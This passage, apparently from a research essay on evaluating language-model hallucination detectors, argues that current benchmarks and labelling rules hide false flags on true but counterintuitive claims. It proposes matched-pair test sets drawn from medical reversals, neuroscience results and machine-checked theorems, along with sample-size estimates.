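The test supports the narrower point that semantic entropy gives weaker warnings once a model has committed to an error. But the test scored only unsupported claims, so it does not show how well the method separates true claims from false ones. The method could still do so if true claims at the same points in the text had even lower entropy. The study also did not test correct new answers. It used a Claude model with web search to check claims for support, so a true claim that nobody had written about would probably have counted as a fabrication.

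When semantic entropy fails, other signals from the model may still help to detect hallucinations. In cases where all of a model's answers agreed, Pawar and colleagues found that median token uncertainty was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven datasets. But the overlap was large: depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations had lower token uncertainty than the median correct case. If the signal were useless, one would expect 50%.

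Chakrabarti concludes that detectors need some outside reference. In another experiment, the oracle monitored the model as it wrote. Where the two disagreed strongly, the system made tokens with unusual values of δ less likely, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35 to 74%. The oracle could help because it was a stronger model, but it can still assign a low probability to a correct answer. If a weaker model gives such an answer, the disagreement could count against that answer.

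## Building test sets of true but counterintuitive claims

Unlike Chakrabarti's test, other tests may label surprising truths correctly but include so few that a detector can wrongly flag a large share of them with little effect on its average score.

### How an average hides false flags

The table gives invented results for a detector tested on 1,000 claims, sorted by whether each claim is true and whether it is unusual.

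| Kind of claim | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truths | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Unusual truths | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Ordinary falsehoods | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Unusual falsehoods | 140 | 112 | 80% |

Overall, the detector flags 272 of the 340 falsehoods (80%) and 108 of the 660 truths (16.4%). If the flag is the only score, the AUROC is (0.80 + 0.836)/2, or about 0.82. That matches the best average for question answering in OpenHalDet, the comparison of 16 detectors by Li and colleagues.

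Among the 200 unusual claims, however, the flag doesn't help separate true claims from false ones. The detector flags 160 of them, of which 48 are true, and leaves 40 unflagged, of which 12 are true. Both rates are 30%, so the AUROC within this group is 0.5. A user who discards every flagged claim loses 48 of the 60 true ones.

The rate of false flags depends on the mix of claims. With 600 unusual truths instead of 60, the same detector would have an overall rate of 45%.

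A detector can also score above chance by flagging unusual claims, whether or not they are true. In this example, 41% of the falsehoods are unusual, compared with 9% of the truths. A detector that flagged every unusual claim and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.66, the same as the highest of semantic entropy's four question-answering averages in OpenHalDet.

Calibration can give a detector the same weakness. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, collect answers that a judge has marked as correct and record the model's entropy, or uncertainty, at each token. A new answer's score is √(F(mean) · F(max)), where F(x) is the share of recorded tokens with an entropy of at most x, and mean and max are the new answer's average and highest token entropy. If these lie at the 90th and 99th percentiles, the score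 is √(0.90 × 0.99), or about 0.94. Answers that score above a threshold count as hallucinations.

Villani and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, false flags become rare as answers get longer. But the proof assumes that the token entropies of correct answers follow one reference distribution, which the method estimates from the recorded answers. If a model is less certain when it gives a correct but unusual answer, the guarantee does not cover that answer. Their eight test sets all contain questions with known answers.

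### What current test sets contain

OpenHalDet is one of the broadest collections available, but only one of its 17 datasets, TruthfulQA, deliberately targets common misconceptions. Eight of the datasets are for question answering, covering science, common sense, trivia, misconceptions, reading comprehension and conversation. Two contain arithmetic word problems, two contain short programming tasks, and the others cover theorem-based science questions, summaries, answers based on retrieved text, tool use and reading in many languages. The shared data format has fields for the question, context, options, and right and wrong reference answers, but none for how surprising an answer is.

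The labels may also be wrong for correct answers that are missing from the references, which Li and colleagues acknowledge are difficult to label automatically. They use GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with the references, and count it as a hallucination if it contradicts them, matches a known wrong answer or adds unsupported content. If GPT-4o-mini marks a correct answer as a hallucination, a detector that flags the answer is scored as right when it should be scored as wrong.

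A detector that ranks answers backwards might also go unnoticed. A higher score can mean a greater risk of hallucination in one method and a lower risk in another, so OpenHalDet applies a common rule to orient the scores. None of its reported AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that the rule may also flip scores that rank answers backwards. If it does, a detector that rated most truths in a dataset as riskier than the falsehoods would appear to work well.

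Some test sets also let a detector succeed by comparing wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six sets and found that four put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a baseline that used only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe on activations scored 0.96, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. OpenHalDet includes questions from HaluEval but has the models write their own answers, so it probably avoids this shortcut.

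### How answer-matching rules distort scores

Many earlier evaluations used a word-matching rule called ROUGE-L instead of a judge. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers into a score. Under a common threshold, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

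Suppose the reference is "Blaenavon" and the model answers "The town is Blaenavon in southeast Wales". The shared word is one of the answer's seven words and the whole reference, so the score is 2 × (1/7) × 1 / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25. The correct answer therefore counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "3 July 1998" shares one word in three, scores 0.33 and counts as correct.

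Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 answers. The reviewers agreed with only about 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of those from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE fails in ordinary use.

The choice of labels also changed which detectors looked best. With Mistral-7B on Google Search questions, eRank, a score based on how many dimensions the activations use, had an AUROC of 0.925 under ROUGE, compared with 0.836 for semantic entropy. Under the judge, eRank fell to 0.678, below semantic entropy at 0.729. Perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from the original score. The paper's figure of 45.9% for this drop comes from dividing the difference by the lower score.

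Length is part of the explanation. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether they were right or wrong. In a separate comparison using the judge's labels, the average length of a model's answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy. A model may need more words for a surprising truth because it has to explain why the usual belief is wrong. A correct answer could then be both labelled wrong and flagged by the detector because of its length.

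Replacing word matching with a capable judge doesn't solve the problem if the judge applies the wrong criterion. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful from factual answers, as Fadeeva and colleagues do, but measures faithfulness against a reference answer instead of retrieved text. If a correct answer adds a true detail missing from the reference, a judge that checks "reference faithfulness" marks it as a hallucination, while a judge that checks "factual correctness" accepts it.

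In one study, a person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and the researchers compared these labels with those of seven language models. The study's counts let us calculate how many of the roughly 499 correct answers each model wrongly marked as hallucinations.

| Judge | Prompt asks for faithfulness | Prompt asks for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% |

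In a separate check, removing the additional details from answers reduced the rate of such errors from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that the details, rather than the core answers, caused many of them. Valjakka and colleagues also class the main labels in Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* study as reference faithfulness, because GPT-4 checked only whether an answer meant the same as the expected one.

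### TruthfulQA and why models now know it

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first widely used test set built on popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, while the best model answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions from human text.

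This makes it the closest thing in OpenHalDet to a test of counterintuitive truths. The table compares three detectors' AUROC on it and on ordinary trivia.

| Model | Semantic entropy: TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Self-evaluation: TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | SAPLMA probe: TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
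| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy and self-evaluation lose most of their value on TruthfulQA, while the probe stays useful. But the probe had the advantage of training on other questions from the same dataset, so it could have learned how the correct answers tend to be worded. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test, the baseline that used only wording scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA, close to SAPLMA's 0.75.

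The table also doesn't show which kind of error increased. AUROC falls both when a detector fails to flag a popular myth and when it flags the true claim that debunks the myth, and only the second error is a false positive.

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, found even lower scores for four detectors, between 0.46 and 0.59, with two 3-billion-parameter models. They blame the labels, which came from a word-matching rule that marked about 60% of the answers as correct, a share they consider implausibly high. But Valjakka and colleagues' human annotator judged 69% of the TruthfulQA answers from somewhat larger models to be correct, so 60% is not obviously wrong. OpenHalDet's results are also low with a different labelling method, so the low scores may be partly due to the detectors themselves.

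Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier on how much a model's activations varied over ten answers. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27, which means it usually ranked true and false answers the wrong way round. They suggest that models repeat popular myths confidently, so the activations vary less for myths than for truths. That would be strong evidence of a detector penalising counterintuitive truths, but a classifier trained on TruthfulQA should have learned to treat low variation as a sign of a false answer.

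The reversal could instead come from how they divided the data. Their version of TruthfulQA contains 817 right and 817 wrong answers. They describe a random split that balances the labels, but do not mention keeping the two answers to each question together. If the ten samples look much the same for both answers, a classifier trained on the wrong answer will tend to label the right one as wrong too. Both answers in a pair therefore have to stay on the same side of the split.

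TruthfulQA's questions have also been public since 2021, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that they have leaked into training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how test questions can reach models through copied dataset files, blog posts that discuss them and collections used for later training. When *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web text for items from various benchmarks, it found both the question and the answer word for word for most of the contaminated items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) emphasises that deleting exact copies doesn't fully solve this, because paraphrases and discussions can still point to the answer.

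The models in Valjakka and colleagues' sample got 30.6% of TruthfulQA answers and 30.3% of TriviaQA answers wrong, so questions about misconceptions were no longer harder for them than trivia. Leaked questions may not be the only reason, since later training also discourages popular myths. Models have already learned many of the TruthfulQA truths that still surprise people, so a detector's acceptance of them does not show that it would accept a true answer to which the model assigns low probability.

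### Where new items could come from

Medicine regularly produces well-documented surprises. After heart attacks, doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, until a trial reported in 1989 that two of them increased deaths. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) searched ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* for articles that tested an established practice. Of 363 such articles, 146 contradicted the practice and 138 upheld it. Test sets can use the contradicting findings as true claims that specialists would once have rejected, and the others as comparisons on similar subjects.

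Most of these reversals are now in textbooks, so they appear in models' training data. Many of the true statements have the form "this treatment does not help", so a probe that reacts to negation could appear to react to surprise. The statements also have to be worded exactly, because a treatment that fails in one group of patients may help another.

Findings published after a model's knowledge cutoff avoid the first problem, at least until developers train the next model. But new findings aren't always surprising, and the surprising ones are more likely to be wrong. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. It obtained a significant result in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the originals, and surprising findings were less likely to replicate. If 20% of the claims labelled true in a test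 set are false, even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-flag rate of 20%.

BrainBench directly measures what surprises experts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and had specialists write a second version of each with a different result. Neuroscientists picked the real version 63.4% of the time, while language models averaged 81.4%.

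The models chose whichever version had the lower perplexity, so BrainBench also tests perplexity as a detector. Perplexity ranked the real result as less risky in 81.4% of pairs. In the other 18.6%, or about 37 pairs for an average model, it would have favoured the false result. Items that were hard for the experts were only slightly more likely to be hard for the models, with a correlation of about 0.15. A test set that measures only human surprise would therefore be a poor measure of surprise to the model.

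The altered abstracts are false only in the sense that the study found something else. If a later experiment contradicts the original result, the altered version might be closer to the truth.

In a 2025 successor on AI research, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues tested how well people and language models could predict which of two research ideas had performed better in experiments. On a set of language-processing ideas, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and a specially trained system was right 64.4% of the time. On 1,585 pairs published after the base model's cutoff, the system reached 77%, while frontier models without this special training did no better than chance. Because human intuition didn't help on the language-processing pairs, they are close to balanced in plausibility. However, which idea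 counts as "better" depends on the experiments chosen, and few of the outcomes amount to general claims.

Mathematics offers the most reliable labels. If birthdays are independent and equally likely on each of 365 days, the probability that at least two people in a group of 41 share a birthday is more than 90%. In a group of 40 it is about 89%, so the same statement about 40 people is false. The two statements differ by one number, and most people would find both surprising.

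Researchers could prove the original statement in Lean and then prove the negation of the altered one. The second proof is needed because an altered theorem can still be true, as it would be if 41 were replaced with 42. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built a related test, *BrokenMath*, by changing problems from recent contests into false statements. GPT-5 accepted the false statement in 29% of cases. To measure false flags, researchers would also need to count how often a detector rejects the true originals.

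Machine-checked theorems can be new to everyone, and their labels don't go out of date. But laypeople can't judge most theorems, so they find them neither surprising nor unsurprising. A detector that does well on theorems, which a model can in principle work out by reasoning, might still fail on medical claims, so a test set should draw on several sources, with results reported separately for each.

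### A matched-pair design

The following steps would help to separate a response to truth from a response to surprise.

1. Write each true claim together with a false one on the same subject. The two should have the same length, grammar and number of negations, and should differ in as few words as possible.
2. Measure the perplexity of both claims under every model in the test, and keep only pairs in which the two values are nearly equal. A pair that matches for one model may not match for another.
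3. Ask people who don't know the answer to estimate the probability that each claim is true, and keep only pairs with similar estimates. Specialists and laypeople should give separate ratings.
4. Record two kinds of surprise for each pair, one from the model's perplexity and the other from the human estimates. This gives four groups of pairs, from familiar to both to surprising to both.
5. Attach the evidence for each label and its date, including any later study that failed to confirm it. The date also shows whether a model could have seen the answer in training.
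6. Choose the detector's threshold on separate ordinary claims, then leave it unchanged and report the share of truths and the share of falsehoods it flags in each group.

Perplexity should therefore be equal within a pair but vary between pairs. A perplexity detector then scores about 0.5 within pairs by design, so perplexity cannot explain a better result from another detector. The pairing serves the same purpose as the dataset of likely and unlikely text that Marks and Tegmark used to check truth probes.

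Reporting both shares in the last step matters because a detector can avoid false flags by flagging nothing. In the invented example, the detector flags 80% of unusual truths, which is bad in itself, but only the equal rate for unusual falsehoods shows that the flag doesn't help separate true unusual claims from false ones.

Researchers should also select the claims before they run any detector. If they collected only claims that one detector had wrongly flagged, that detector would have a false-flag rate of 100% on the test set, however well it did on other surprising claims.

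Pairs work well for truth probes and P(True), which can score a supplied statement. Semantic entropy scores the question, so both claims in a pair would get the same value. To test this detector, researchers would have to turn the claims into questions, let the model answer them, and compare how often the detector wrongly flags correct answers to ordinary and surprising questions. People should check whether the model's answers are correct, because a matching rule is likely to misjudge correct answers to surprising questions.

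### How many true claims a test needs

If a detector flags a share p of n independent true claims, the 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting p to 0.5 and the margin to 0.05 gives

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

For the same margin of error, measuring a rate of 50% takes the most claims, while a rate of 80% takes about 246 and a rate of 10% about 138. With the 60 unusual truths in the invented example, a measured rate of 80% would mean the true rate is likely between 70% and 90%.

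The figure of 384 applies to each group a study reports on. Four groups would need 1,536 true claims and, in a paired design, as many false ones. Comparing two groups takes more claims per group, because both rates are uncertain. To estimate the difference between two rates near 50% to within five points, a study needs about 768 true claims per group.

Claims from the same source are not fully independent, which further raises the number of claims needed. Suppose each paper supplies four claims and the detector's errors on them have a correlation of 0.3. The test set must then grow by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, from 384 claims to about 730.

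Existing sources are too small for such a test set. OpenHalDet holds back 20% of each dataset for testing, which for TruthfulQA is about 163 questions. If a model answers 70% of these correctly, 114 answers remain for measuring false flags, with a margin of error of about nine points. Medical reversals appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* at a rate of about 15 a year, so one journal would take 26 years to publish 384 after a model's cutoff. A set like BrainBench would need about 2,065 pairs to include 384 in which the average model assigns the true version a lower probability.

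For semantic entropy, the number of questions needed also depends on how often the model is right. If it answers a quarter of the surprising questions correctly, researchers need 1,536 questions to get 384 correct answers. With ten samples per question, the model has to generate 15,360 answers.
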